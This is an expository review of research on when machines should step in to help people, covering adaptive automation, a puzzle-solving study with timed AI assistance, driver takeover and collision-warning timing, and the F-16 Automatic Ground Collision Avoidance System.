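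Control can also switch between the person and the computer on a schedule. In Kaber and Endsley's *The effects of level of automation and adaptive automation on human performance* (2004), the computer handled the main task for 20%, 40% or 60% of the time, at a low, intermediate or high level of automation. A low level gave the best performance on the main task. Intermediate levels improved people's awareness of the situation but not their performance or workload. Longer automated periods freed people to do better on a second, monitoring task. The two benefits did not combine, because the level that was best for the main task did not give its best results with the longest automated periods. A designer therefore needs to know which task matters more before choosing how long the computer should stay in control.

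Johnson (2025), in *Teaming With Technology*, pooled 35 experiments on adaptive automation. Compared with fixed automation or manual work, adaptive automation improved performance by about 0.35 standard deviations and reduced workload by about 0.50. These averages mix the benefit of having help with the benefit of timing it well, because some comparison groups had no help. Johnson found the strongest gains with triggers based on the person's state, and the smallest and least consistent with triggers based on performance. One possible explanation is that operators resent a machine that takes over before they can correct a small slip themselves. The ranking is still tentative, because Bailey and colleagues found almost no benefit from using brain signals to time help when the comparison group received help on the same schedule.

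### A timer that people set themselves

Luo, Caetano and colleagues (2026) come closest to testing a deferral window directly in *How Users Perceive Mixed-Initiative AI*. They recruited 66 people online to solve Rush Hour puzzles, where players slide cars around a six-by-six grid until a red car can leave. One group of 22 had no help. A second group could press a button and choose how many moves the computer would make. Before each puzzle, the third group set a timer for when the computer would step in and chose how many moves it would make, for instance five moves after ten idle seconds. Selecting or moving a car reset the timer.

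Each puzzle came with a $3 budget, which fell by one cent a second and by five cents for every move the computer made. The computer always followed the shortest solution from the current position. Players in both groups could stop the computer partway, but those in the timer group had to choose their settings before seeing the puzzle and couldn't change them once it had begun.

| | Button group | Timer group |
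|---|---|---|
| Puzzles in which the computer helped | 77 of 110 | 75 of 109 |
| Computer's moves in those puzzles | 24.2 | 21.1 |
| Mean pause before help | 4.7 seconds | 7.3 seconds |
| Rating of the AI's helpfulness, out of 7 | 4.1 | 5.0 |
| Rating of the quality and amount of help, out of 7 | 3.8 | 4.8 |

All three groups got about equally far with the puzzles. The groups with help wasted fewer moves, but the help didn't pay for itself. Players without help finished with significantly more money than the timer group, and the button group did no better than the timer group. With only 22 people in each group, the study could have been too small to detect a modest difference in performance.

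In the button group, the typical pause before a request for help was longer than about 92% of the same player's pauses between moves in that puzzle, so a long pause was a reasonable sign that the player was stuck. But about one in twelve pauses between moves was even longer, so a timer set to the typical pre-request pause would sometimes have interrupted a player who was about to move.

These figures fit the stopping rule, which favours a finite timer here only if a longer silence makes the player's next move less likely. Waiting also cost much less than helping, at about seven cents for an average wait of 7.3 seconds, compared with about 31 cents for the six or so moves that followed. A player in this position has good reason to wait a few seconds longer before paying.

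The timer group's higher ratings are weaker evidence than the study's summary suggests. Neither difference in the table was statistically significant before adjustment (p = 0.097 for helpfulness and 0.063 for quality). Both became significant when Luo and colleagues adjusted for how often players had used help or for how far they had got, but not when they adjusted for the money left. Four of the fifteen adjusted comparisons, covering five rating scales with three adjustments each, were significant. The adjustments are also questionable, because the timer could have affected both the amount of help and the progress.

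Players' comments suggest why some may have preferred the timer. One said the help "felt like a gentle nudge rather than taking over completely". A player in the button group, unaware that another group had something similar, wanted the computer to offer a suggestion after a period of indecision. But one timer user would rather have had a button. Among players who had no help, ten of the twelve who planned their moves systematically said they would want it only on request, while five of the nine who worked by trial and error preferred help prompted by failed attempts. A single waiting time would probably not suit both kinds of player.

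Luo and colleagues also describe a 2024 experiment by Kuang and colleagues, in which people evaluated software and received suggestions before, during or after a possible problem appeared. The timing did not significantly affect the quality of their analysis, but they preferred suggestions that came immediately after the problem.

### Answering before the machine does

An assistant that gives advice can also hold back by hiding its answer until the person has committed to one. The deferral window then lasts until the person answers, so it has no fixed length.

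*To Trust or to Think* (2021) tested *cognitive forcing functions*, which are designs that make people think before relying on a machine, for example by requiring them to answer first. The paper found that these designs reduced over-reliance (accepting wrong recommendations) more than simply showing an explanation did. It also found a trade-off between how well people performed with a system and how much they liked and trusted it. The benefit was greater for people who score high on "need for cognition", a measure of how much someone enjoys effortful thinking.

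Committing to an answer may also make people resist good advice. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), 27 participants answered, rated their confidence from one to five, and then saw the AI's prediction. In the 206 cases where the two answers differed, the odds of adopting the AI's answer fell by 42% with each extra point of confidence, after allowing for whether the person and the AI were correct. Keeping a confident answer is sensible if confidence tracks accuracy, but otherwise people reject correct advice as readily as wrong advice.

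Suppose a person and a machine disagree in 100 cases, and the machine is right in 70 of them and the person in 30. If the person accepts the machine's answer 80% of the time, whether it is right or wrong, their final answer is correct in 62 cases. If answering first lowers the person's acceptance of wrong advice to 50% and of right advice to 70%, the number of correct answers rises to 64. If it lowers both to 50%, the number falls to 50. Over-reliance falls by the same amount either way, so a designer can't tell from a study that reports only over-reliance whether people make better decisions.

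Medical evidence points against having the human answer first, at least as a general rule. *Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration* (Moghaddam and Alipour, 2026) reviewed 50 works, including an analysis of 52 clinical studies. In those studies, clinicians did better when they had the AI's advice from the start than when they received it after their own reading, although the law tends to favour giving the advice afterwards. Senior clinicians gained almost nothing from advice that came after their reading. They may have been good enough not to need it, or too attached to their first reading to use it. These explanations call for different remedies, and comparing the two orders doesn't distinguish between them.

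Having the person answer first also leaves a record of what they would have done alone. In *Beyond AI advice* (2026), when participants had given an initial answer, researchers could count how often they switched to correct and to incorrect advice. When participants hadn't, researchers had to infer this by comparing them with a separate group who never saw the AI. The paper also reports that accuracy improves when the person and the AI judge independently and a rule combines their answers. This keeps the AI from influencing the person's judgment, and the person doesn't have to weigh its advice afterwards. The arrangement suits a diagnosis better than a failing web service, where the first action may change the situation for everyone else.

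### Robots, and people who ease off

A physical robot can hold back by slowing down. Berretta, Tausch and Glogowski (2025), in *Maybe adaptive (not adaptable) automation in production*, had 27 people assemble gearboxes with a robot arm. For some, the robot adjusted its speed automatically to how close the person was. Others set the speed with buttons, and a comparison group worked at a constant speed. The group with automatic adjustment had the fastest production times and felt most absorbed in the work. People with the buttons reported more autonomy but also higher demands, similar to the burden that Bailey and colleagues found in students who used a space bar. The groups were small, and Berretta and colleagues present the results as hypotheses for later work. The robot's problem was also easier than that of an agent watching a service, because the robot could measure distance directly and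 a change of speed is easy to reverse.

People may also try less hard when a machine shares the job, an effect psychologists call *social loafing* when the partners are human. The failure-detection task of Bailey and colleagues shows how hard this effect is to identify when the partner is a machine. An automatic system corrected most faults, and students had to catch the rest. They caught 90.9% of the missed faults when the system missed 35% of all faults, compared with 79.6% when it missed 10%.

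Students may have put less effort into watching a system that rarely failed. But rare faults are also harder to notice at any level of effort, and it would have been sensible to shift attention from a reliable machine to the other two tasks. To show that people try less hard, an experiment would need to compare the same task, with equally rare faults, done alone and beside a machine. Students and the machine together still did better when the system was more reliable, leaving about two of every 100 faults uncorrected, compared with about three when it was less reliable. The danger is greatest where a single missed fault can do serious harm.

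Handing work back can restore some attention. Montgomery describes a 1996 experiment by Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy in which participants did three simulated flight tasks, including engine monitoring. Participants who were briefly given back the engine monitoring, under a rule based on performance, became better at detecting errors than those whose engine monitoring stayed automatic throughout. This gives some experimental support to Bainbridge's advice to schedule periods of hands-on control. *A Neuroergonomics Approach to Mental Workload, Engagement and Human Performance* describes a more elaborate search-and-rescue system that estimated the operator's attention and shifted authority between operator and robots to keep the operator from withdrawing effort.

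### How far the results carry over

The missions in the drone experiment lasted five minutes and a Rush Hour session took about half an hour, but skills fade and habits of reliance form over months. Only 11 of the 50 works that Moghaddam and Alipour reviewed followed people beyond a single episode. None of the experiments in Johnson's analysis measured whether people kept their skills long term. Two tested manual performance after the automation was gone; one found no difference and the other found a slight decline.

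The stakes were also low. Rush Hour players received a bonus equal to their average remaining budget over seven puzzles, so failing a puzzle completely cost them at most 43 cents. The helper never chose a bad move, so the experiment could not show what happens when a machine steps in and makes things worse. For example, an agent that restores the wrong version of a service could do far more damage than the delay it was meant to prevent.

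Volunteers also knew that help might come. Those in the drone experiment received training on the aid beforehand, and the Rush Hour players chose their own waiting time. A timer user who wanted help could get it only by sitting still, so some of those 7.3-second pauses were probably requests for help, whereas a pause in the button group could only be thinking or hesitation.

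## Driving experiments on how long people need and when warnings should come

A driver who does nothing for seven seconds on a motorway may hit the car in front, whereas a Rush Hour player who waits that long loses seven cents. Researchers have timed drivers' responses in well over a hundred experiments.

In a *takeover* experiment, a self-driving car hands control to the driver. In a *collision warning* experiment, the driver is already in control, and the car signals a danger that the driver may have missed. Both measure how quickly a person who is present acts, and produce a *response-time distribution*, which gives the chance that the person has acted by each moment after the problem appears. The models of waiting require this distribution as an input.

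The designer must work out how early the car should request a takeover, and how long it can delay a warning in case the driver brakes unprompted.

### A standard takeover trial

Takeover experiments concern cars that can drive themselves under limited conditions. The driver may read or watch a film, but must resume control when the car reaches a situation it cannot handle. A *takeover request* is the signal to do so, usually a sound, a light or a vibration. The *time budget* is the time from that request until the automation can no longer handle the situation.

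*Adaptive Takeover Time Budgets in Conditionally Automated Driving* (Liang, 2026) describes a typical trial. Fifty-seven drivers aged 18 to 72 did a memory task in a simulator while the simulated car drove itself. At an unpredictable moment, the car issued a takeover request, and the driver had seven seconds to change lanes before a collision. Each driver did this nine times, once for each combination of three traffic densities and three levels of memory-task difficulty. After each takeover, drivers rated their satisfaction and the risk they had felt, and said how many more or fewer seconds they would have liked.

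*Takeover time* runs from the request to the driver's first deliberate steering or braking, which researchers usually define as turning the wheel by more than two degrees or pressing the brake pedal more than a tenth of the way down. Drivers put their hands back on the wheel sooner, but Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, a review of 100 articles, set aside hands-on-wheel time as a measure because it changes little between situations and probably reflects reflex more than understanding.

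After the first input, the driver still has to get round the obstacle. In Liang's trial, every driver avoided a collision every time, but in heavier traffic they braked harder, steered more sharply and came closer to hitting something. Measuring only takeover time would miss this. Similarly, after an engineer enters the first command to repair a web service, the repair may take much longer or fail, so an agent watching the service shouldn't treat that command as the end of the incident.

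### What makes drivers faster or slower

Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, pooled 129 experiments with 4,556 participants. They collected 520 average takeover times, one for each group of drivers in each condition. These averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72. The longest came from an experiment in which a countdown gave drivers a minute to take over. Individual times vary even more, because averaging hides differences between drivers.

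The table shows how the average changed when researchers varied one thing within the same experiment.

| Change | Effect on average takeover time |
|---|---|
| A longer time budget instead of a shorter one | 1.35 seconds slower |
| Using a handheld device | 1.33 seconds slower |
| Eyes closed before the request | 1.19 seconds slower |
| Other traffic on the road | 0.49 seconds slower |
| A request the driver could anticipate | 0.54 seconds faster |
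| A second takeover instead of a first | 1.00 second faster |
| A sound or vibration instead of only a visual signal | 1.41 seconds faster |

The figures for closed eyes, traffic, anticipation and type of signal each rest on five or fewer studies.

The most important finding for anyone setting a deferral window is that drivers take longer to respond when they have more time. In a 2013 experiment by Gold and colleagues, included in a review by Liang and colleagues, drivers took an average of 2.10 seconds to take over with a five-second budget and 2.89 seconds with a seven-second budget. Zhang and colleagues attribute such differences to motivation, since drivers with time to spare check their mirrors and adjust their seating position before they touch the controls. Takeover time therefore depends partly on choice as well as ability.

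This breaks the assumption in the simplest models of waiting that the window does not affect the person's response rate. A designer who lengthens the time budget to match observed takeover times will observe longer ones. The extra time is often harmless in driving, because a driver who has checked the mirrors is better prepared. Zhang and colleagues cite several experiments in which drivers with short time budgets or heavy mental workloads responded quickly but braked or steered dangerously hard.

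Motivation may also explain why age had no consistent effect. Older people are slower in simple reaction tests, but they may drive more cautiously and take over promptly even when they don't have to.

The benefit of practice makes these results harder to apply to real driving. In 92 of the 129 experiments, the same drivers went through several conditions. Many of the averages therefore include responses from people who had taken over a few minutes earlier, whereas a driver on the road may not have seen a takeover request for weeks.

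### Slow responders

Takeover times are right-skewed. Most drivers respond within a few seconds, but a minority take much longer, and these slow responses pull the average above the typical time. A window equal to the average is therefore too short for many people.

For example, Liang and colleagues list an experiment by Li, Blythe and colleagues (2018) in which older drivers who had been reading took an average of 4.33 seconds to touch the controls, with a standard deviation of 1.84. If their times followed a lognormal distribution, a common right-skewed distribution, half would have responded within 4.0 seconds, but about 42% would have needed longer than the average. About 8% would have needed more than seven seconds, and 99% would have responded within 10.3 seconds. These drivers were under little time pressure, so some could probably have responded sooner. The example illustrates how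 much response times can vary and does not set a safe limit.

Takeover times also vary more in conditions where the average is longer. Zhang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.82 between a condition's average takeover time and its standard deviation. Allowing three seconds more than the average therefore gives enough time to a smaller share of drivers in the conditions where drivers are slowest.

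Published averages understate how long drivers need, because researchers usually leave out drivers who never responded. This is another case of censoring, since the trial ends when the simulated car reaches the obstacle. Crashes also depend on extreme cases, such as a driver who has fallen asleep, which an experiment with twenty or fifty alert volunteers will almost never capture. For these reasons, Zhang and colleagues decline to derive a safe time budget from their data.

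### How much time to add

Liang and colleagues argue against giving every driver thirty seconds to take over, even if slow drivers need ten or more. They propose that takeover outcomes follow an *inverted U* as the time budget grows. With too little time, drivers overreact or crash. Outcomes improve as the budget passes the time the driver needs, because the driver can also take in the situation. Beyond some point, more time adds little safety, and outcomes slowly decline. A driver who sees nothing wrong ahead may mistake an early request for a false alarm and ignore it.

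The rising side of the curve has much better support than the falling side. Liang and colleagues present the curve as a qualitative sketch, and their evidence for the decline is mixed. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), cited by Liang, found that drivers were most satisfied with an interval of seven seconds and paid more attention to their other task when they had nine. But Yin and Pan (2020) found that elderly drivers preferred 45 seconds to 15. Wan and Wu (2018) tested intervals from 3 to 60 seconds and judged ten seconds acceptable for a safe and efficient takeover. The decline, where it occurs, seems to affect comfort and attention more than safety.

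A single number cannot suit every driver or road. Tanshi and Söffker (2022) found seven seconds too long at 80 km/h but suitable at 100 to 130. Liang and colleagues therefore propose that the car calculate a budget for each takeover:

time budget = predicted takeover time + takeover buffer

The prediction would be based on the traffic, the position of the driver's hands and feet, and the driver's gaze. The buffer leaves time to complete the manoeuvre and allows for errors in the prediction.

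Liang and colleagues estimated the buffer from ten experiments that had recommended a time budget, subtracting the takeover time from each recommendation. The takeover time averaged 2.65 seconds and the buffer 6.00 seconds. The average buffer depends heavily on which budgets were tested, because in eight of the ten experiments the recommended budget was at least as long as the longest one tested. One experiment recommended 15 seconds, and without it the average buffer falls to about 5.3 seconds.

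Li, Wang and colleagues (2021) varied the buffer from three to six seconds. Liang and colleagues report that four seconds was the shortest buffer that met a preset limit on collisions. In the dissertation, Liang instead reports that drivers completed every takeover and preferred four seconds. By both accounts, four seconds was enough in that experiment.

Liang's own trial appears to favour a longer buffer, but it did not vary the buffer independently. Drivers were most satisfied and felt least at risk when five or six seconds remained after their first input. Everyone had seven seconds in total, so these drivers had acted within the first two. They may have felt safer and more satisfied because they were skilled or attentive, or because the scene was easy. Six seconds was also close to the longest buffer possible, so the trial could not show whether a longer one would have been better.

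The drivers' stated preferences are more informative on that point, and most wanted more than seven seconds. Those who had taken over within about two seconds wanted a median buffer of 6.35 seconds, and slower drivers wanted 5.30. Liang's rule therefore adds 6.35 seconds to a predicted takeover time of three seconds or less, and 5.30 seconds to a longer one. The resulting budgets were closer to what drivers wanted than a fixed seven seconds, with a 13% smaller average error. But Liang derived and tested the rule on preferences from the same 57 people, none of whom drove with an adaptive budget. The rule can also give a slower driver less time. A driver with a predicted takeover time of 2.9 seconds would get 9.25 seconds, while one with a predicted time of 3.1 would get only 8.4.

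These results support a buffer of about four to six seconds for a single lane change in a simulator. Mercedes-Benz gives drivers ten seconds on the road, so a five-second buffer would leave five seconds for the takeover. In the lognormal example, nearly three in ten of the older readers would take longer than that to touch the controls, which would shorten the buffer.

### From simulators to real cars

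Takeovers in real cars look much faster. Favarò, Eurich and Rizvi (2019) examined 1,143 cases from road tests of automated cars in California. The average takeover time ranged from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds across four manufacturers. Liang and colleagues calculated an overall average of 1.14 seconds from these data, less than half the 2.72 seconds in the meta-analysis.

The people in the road tests were there to test the cars and had good reason to watch for trouble, while many simulator participants were reading or using a phone when the request came. The shorter road-test average therefore doesn't show that real drivers need only half as long. Only five of the experiments that Zhang and colleagues pooled used real cars, too few to tell whether the vehicle or the driver's state explains the difference. Across the pooled experiments, the simulator's realism made no significant difference to takeover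 time.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that drivers may respond more slowly in a simulator because they feel less at risk. They expect the direction of an effect to carry over to the road even if its size in seconds does not. We can therefore be fairly confident that holding a phone slows a driver's response, but less confident that the delay is 1.33 seconds.

### When a warning should come

A *forward collision warning* system monitors the vehicle ahead and sounds an alarm when a crash looks likely. Unlike automatic emergency braking, it leaves the braking to the driver. A designer must delay the alarm to give an attentive driver the chance to brake unprompted, and several experiments have measured the drawbacks of that delay.

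Lee, Ries and colleagues, in *Can Collision Warning Systems Mitigate Distraction Due to In-Vehicle Devices?*, tested 120 drivers in a large moving simulator. They told the drivers they were there to judge how realistic it felt. From time to time, a voice asked the driver to press a button near the mirror and count how often the digit four appeared in a rapid series. Twice, pressing the button also made the car in front brake suddenly while the driver was looking away.

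| | Early warning | Late warning | No warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Situations that ended in a collision | 8.8% | 22.5% | 45.5% |
| Time until the driver released the accelerator | 1.35 seconds | 2.10 seconds | 2.21 seconds |

The early warning worked by getting drivers to take their feet off the accelerator sooner. Warnings did not make drivers apply the brake faster once they had released the accelerator, or press it harder, according to the journal version of the study (Lee, McGehee and colleagues, 2002, *Collision Warning Timing, Driver Distraction, and Driver Response to Imminent Rear-End Collisions*).

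The late warning's effect is more puzzling. It halved collisions, but drivers released the accelerator only 0.11 seconds earlier on average, a difference that was not statistically significant. The warning may have helped mainly the slowest drivers, who have little influence on the average but probably account for many of the crashes. If so, a late warning can protect the slowest drivers while leaving most drivers to respond by themselves.

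Another twenty drivers did the same drives without the counting task, half of them with the early warning. These undistracted drivers crashed in 14.2% of situations without the warning and 0.7% with it, so the warning also helped people who were watching the road. Every situation was a real emergency, so the experiment did not test how drivers react to warnings they do not need.

Drivers prefer early alarms. Abe and Richardson (2005), in *Alarm timing, trust and driver expectation for forward collision warning systems*, tested alarm timing in a simulator at three speeds and two following distances. When an alarm sounded after drivers had begun to brake, they considered it late and trusted the system substantially less. Their trust depended more on how promptly the alarm came than on how much it improved their braking.

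An alarm that sounds after the driver has begun to brake is a *nuisance intervention*, a warning or action that the person finds needless because they were already handling the situation. The delay let the driver act first, but to the driver the machine seemed slow. An obvious remedy is to cancel the alarm as soon as the driver touches the brake, so that attentive drivers never hear it.

Late alarms can also do harm. *The impact of trust on driver response to forward collision warning systems* (Abe, 2005), a series of five studies, found that a late alarm could delay braking when drivers had left a long gap to the car in front. Perhaps, with room to spare, they waited for the alarm to confirm the danger.

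In *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, Song and Wolfe (2026) measured the effect of timing more finely. Forty-six young drivers watched dashcam clips lasting one to five seconds and pressed a key to show whether a hazard was on the left or the right. Three beeps sounded either half a second before the hazard began, a quarter of a second before, as it began, or a tenth of a second after. Some clips had no sound.

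Drivers responded faster with beeps than without them, whatever the timing. When the beeps came with the hazard, drivers responded 0.29 seconds after it began. Beeps half a second earlier brought the response forward by only about a fifth of a second, to 0.08 seconds after the hazard began. Drivers could respond that soon because the danger often developed gradually. Accuracy was above 90% throughout, but about 3% lower with the earliest beeps than in a separate block of clips without beeps. Some drivers may have guessed before they could see what was wrong.

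### When warnings did not help

Every clip in that first experiment contained a hazard, so the beeps were never false. In a second experiment, Song and Wolfe showed 48 other drivers clips, only half of which contained a hazard. The beeps sounded in 100 of the 200 clips in the main block. Of those 100 warnings, 80 were correct for one group and 50 for the other.

The warnings made no significant difference to how quickly or accurately either group detected hazards, even the group whose warnings were mostly correct. That group still got 20 false alarms in a session, whereas several earlier experiments that found some benefit had eight or fewer. Drivers were also undistracted and already located hazards correctly 93% of the time, which left little room for improvement. The result shows that false alarms can cancel the benefit of a well-timed warning, but not how many a distracted driver on a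 real road would tolerate.

In *Comparison of Experienced and Novice Drivers' Visual and Driving Behaviors*, participants drove a simulator for about six hours over six weeks. Half of them had a warning that sounded whenever they were less than 3.5 seconds from hitting the car in front. Once they were that close, drivers with the warning took longer to brake than drivers without it. The paper suggests that these situations were not very urgent and that drivers needed time to interpret the alarm.

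Yet drivers with the warning had far fewer near-collisions, 2.5 on average compared with 7.05. The alarm sounded only once the car had crossed the 3.5-second threshold that defined a near-collision, so it can't have prevented them directly. The benefit must have come from how people drove the rest of the time, when they seem to have kept the extra margin mentioned earlier. This also makes the braking times hard to compare, since the few remaining near-collisions in the warned group may have been of a different kind.

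Repetition can distort warning experiments as it does takeover experiments. *Effects of forward collision warning and repeated event exposure on emergency braking* (Aust, Engström and Viström, 2013) found that the effect of a warning depended strongly on how many times drivers had already faced a braking car and how closely they were following it. Drivers who have seen the car ahead brake hard three times in an hour expect it to happen again, so they have little need of a warning.

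### Early warnings and needless ones

Jones and Hansman explain in *Approaches to Enhance Driver Situational Assessment Aids* that an earlier alarm gives the driver more time to avoid a hazard but is also more likely to be unnecessary, because the sensor was wrong or the hazard would have gone away anyway. Frequent unnecessary alarms make drivers trust the alarms less, and so make them less likely to respond.

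Suppose an attentive driver who is closing on slower traffic starts to brake between six and three seconds before a collision would occur, with each moment equally likely. An alarm set at five seconds would sound in two-thirds of these ordinary approaches, and an alarm set at 3.5 seconds would sound in one-sixth. Suppose also that there is one distracted approach for every 100 ordinary ones, and that a distracted driver needs four seconds after the alarm to avoid a crash. For every 100 ordinary approaches, the earlier alarm would then give about 67 needless warnings and prevent one crash. The later alarm would give about 17 needless warnings but prevent no crashes, because it would sound half a second too late for the distracted driver.

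Drivers who find a warning a nuisance can switch it off and lose its protection. According to the trade magazine Automotive Fleet, researchers from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety checked 184 Hondas brought in for servicing in Virginia. Only one had its forward collision warning turned off, but two-thirds had the lane departure warning turned off. The count doesn't explain the difference, but it does show that drivers will keep one warning on and turn another off in the same car.

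Early alarms also create dependence. In *The influence of alarm timing on driver response to collision warning systems*, Abe and Richardson (2006) studied how drivers responded when the system made mistakes. Drivers used to early alarms tended to respond to false ones, and they reacted late when an alarm failed to sound in a critical situation. Drivers used to late alarms were reluctant to respond to false ones, and a missing alarm did not affect them. Like Bainbridge's plant operators, drivers who can rely on an early alarm may watch less carefully. A later alarm keeps them in the habit of watching the road but helps less when they look away.

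A milder early signal might ease the conflict. Matsuoka tested an early notification, and drivers found it acceptable when the risk of collision was medium or high. It is still unclear whether it would work at low risk, and low-risk situations are by far the most common.

A car could also vary the timing with the driver's attention. Lee and colleagues suggest warning earlier when the car detects that the driver is on the phone. In the example above, a car that could always detect whether the driver was distracted could set the alarm at five seconds for distracted drivers and three for attentive ones, which would prevent the same crash with no needless warnings.

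Real sensors would do worse, because drivers can look at the road without paying attention to it. Lee and colleagues' counting task took drivers' eyes off the road and slowed their response by 0.43 seconds. The researchers compared this with a separate experiment in which talking to a computer slowed drivers' response by 0.31 seconds, even though they could keep their eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel. A camera that tracked only their eyes would have classed them as attentive and delayed the alarm.

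## Aircraft and cars that step in at the last moment

A car that delays its alarm for attentive drivers has to detect whether the driver is attentive, and it can get this wrong. Some systems largely avoid this problem by waiting until almost no one could still act in time. The best-documented example is the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which the US Air Force began installing on F-16 fighters in 2014. It takes control of an aircraft that is about to hit the ground, pulls up, and returns control to the pilot.

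### Six warning systems

Fighter pilots sometimes fly an undamaged aircraft into the ground. They may have lost track of which way is up, fixed their attention on a target, or fainted in a tight turn as blood drained from the brain. Such crashes cause 75% of F-16 pilot deaths, according to Air Force Magazine. Engineers had already tried six warning systems on the F-16, but Amy Burns, who managed the collision-avoidance program at the Air Force Research Laboratory, told the magazine that the accident rate per flight hour hadn't changed.

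An unconscious pilot can't respond to a warning, and a disoriented one may respond wrongly. Many warnings also came so early that pilots ignored them or switched the systems off. *Optimal Recovery Trajectories for Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance Systems (Auto GCAS)* (Suplisson, 2015) reports no statistically significant change over 40 years in the rate at which US military fighters crashed this way, despite better training and newer warnings. The warnings may still have saved some pilots, because these crashes are so rare that a modest improvement could go undetected.

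### Why preventing collisions comes third

The designers of Auto GCAS set three requirements, in order of priority: do no harm, do not interfere, and prevent collisions. According to Airman Magazine's *Point Of Recovery*, the first means that the system must not cause a loss of control, exceed the limits of the aircraft or pilot, or put either in danger. The second means that it must let pilots fly low, attack ground targets and keep close formation.

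The first requirement means the system sometimes does nothing when it might have helped. For instance, if it can't confirm which way up the aircraft is, it switches itself off, because pulling up while inverted would send the aircraft into the ground.

The second requirement outranks the third because pilots can turn the system off. Suppose one version prevents 98% of crashes when it is on, but annoys pilots so much that they turn it off for 30% of flights. Another acts later and prevents only 90%, but pilots leave it on. If the danger is the same on every flight, the first version prevents 69% of crashes overall and the second 90%. The gap would probably be wider in practice, since pilots have most reason to turn off an intrusive system on low-level flights, where they need it most.

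Interviews support this ranking. Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015) spoke to 15 test pilots for *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* and found that they trusted Auto GCAS mainly because it avoided false alarms. These pilots had extensive experience with the system, so their views may not match those of pilots new to it.

### Measuring when a pilot would pull up

To stay out of the way, the system had to act later than an alert pilot would. Test pilots at Edwards Air Force Base in California helped establish how late that was in 1997. They dived towards the ground and started an automatic recovery when they no longer felt comfortable waiting. Using the same automatic manoeuvre every time removed differences in how each pilot flew it. If a run felt comfortable, they started the recovery lower on the next one. They rated their anxiety after each run.

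The researchers measured each decision by the *time available*, the time left before the automatic recovery could no longer clear the ground. A threshold of 1.5 seconds separated needless recoveries from acceptable ones. A test pilot quoted by Aviation Today describes this limit as 1.5 seconds from hitting the ground, but Suplisson's definition is more exact because an aircraft passes the last point of recovery before it reaches the ground.

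Driving researchers usually time a response from the moment a problem appears. The Edwards tests measured how long before the deadline the pilot responded, which suits a pilot who has seen the ground all along and is choosing when to pull up. Timing from the deadline also works better than setting a fixed minimum height. A fast, steep dive needs far more room for recovery than a shallow one, so any single height would be too low for the steep dive or needlessly high for the shallow one.

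The test pilots were alert experts who had planned their dives and knew where the ground was, so we can't infer from their limit how early a confused pilot would need help.

### The last second

Auto GCAS activates when 0.25 to 0.8 seconds are left to avoid hitting the ground, according to Air Force Magazine. An alert pilot would normally have pulled up at least 0.7 seconds earlier. That leaves too little time for an unaided pilot but enough for a computer.

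Before takeoff, the pilot loads a digital map of the terrain. In flight, the computer finds the aircraft's position from satellite and inertial navigation data, and repeatedly calculates the path the aircraft would follow if recovery began immediately. It compares that path with the highest ground ahead, plus a safety margin. As the path nears the margin, two arrow-shaped marks converge on the pilot's display and a warning sounds. If the path is about to touch the margin, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 G, five times the force of gravity. The pilot regains control once the aircraft is clear.

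The pilot can override the manoeuvre or add to it. In the first save, the pilot helped by pulling 7 G and recovered roughly 1,300 feet higher than the system would have alone.

Such a late intervention makes sense under the models of waiting. Flying towards the ground does almost no harm until the last point of recovery, after which the aircraft will crash. If an alert pilot's choice is worth even slightly more than the machine's, the best deferral window ends just before that point, leaving a margin for errors in the calculation.

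Even this late, many activations could be unnecessary. Suppose the pilot is incapacitated in one dive out of 10,000, and 99.9% of alert pilots pull up before the system acts. It would still activate for about ten alert pilots for every incapacitated one. The designers therefore needed the system to act only after nearly every alert pilot would have pulled up. Basing the timing on a typical pilot's response would have made it act far too early.

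### Saves, needless activations and losses

The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. *Auto GCAS*, from Lockheed Martin, which helped develop the system, gives a count of 12 aircraft and 13 pilots. Neither count is dated.

One of the saved pilots was a student who fainted in a turn of more than 8 G. The aircraft fell from an altitude of over three miles to below 4,400 feet in seconds while the instructor repeatedly radioed the student to recover. Auto GCAS rolled the aircraft upright and put it into a climb. The radio calls were in effect another warning, and the student couldn't respond to them either.

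A count of saves has no control group. Once the aircraft has pulled up, nobody can observe whether the pilot would have done so, which is another case of censoring. An unconscious pilot with half a second left would almost certainly have died, but it is less clear whether a conscious pilot who was already reaching for the stick would have.

Past losses offer a rough comparison. Suplisson lists 17 F-16s lost between 2000 and 2013 in crashes that Auto GCAS could have prevented, or about 1.2 a year. The Air Force Research Laboratory counted ten aircraft that the system had saved by July 2020, or about 1.7 a year. The second rate may be higher because some of those ten would have escaped anyway, but with numbers this small the difference could easily be chance.

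The fall in crashes is better evidence than the count of saves. FAA VAIL Project's *The Ground Collision Avoidance System*, a guide to building such systems for other aircraft, reports no crashes of this kind in F-16s in more than eight years since installation. The earlier rate would have produced about ten, and even two would be too few to attribute comfortably to chance. However, training, missions and flying hours may also have changed between the two periods.

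The claim of zero losses also depends on which aircraft and accidents are counted. In April 2018, an F-16 of the Thunderbirds display team crashed after its pilot fainted in a half-loop that reached 8.56 G. The *United States Air Force Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report* says the pilot began to move the controls again about one second before impact. The board's summary doesn't mention Auto GCAS, so the accident is not evidence that an active system failed. But Auto GCAS is meant to prevent this kind of crash, so anyone who claims zero losses should explain why this one doesn't count.

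Another F-16 crashed near Kunsan, South Korea, in December 2023. Seventh Air Force's *Navigation system failure, severe weather, spatial disorientation lead to F-16C crash* attributes the loss to the failure of the combined satellite and inertial navigation system in bad weather. Auto GCAS needs the same kind of data, so a failure that leaves the pilot without instruments can also disable the automatic rescue. Auto GCAS also doesn't prevent mid-air collisions, which account for about 24% of F-16 losses.

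Needless activations are harder to count. Jaros (2016), in *In the Seat With AGCAS*, quotes a test squadron pilot who recalled three in 1,000 flying hours. Early users also complained about activations during strafing, when a pilot dives to fire at a ground target. The same pilot said these happened when the aircraft was slow and shallow, or very fast and steep, not when pilots flew the attack as taught.

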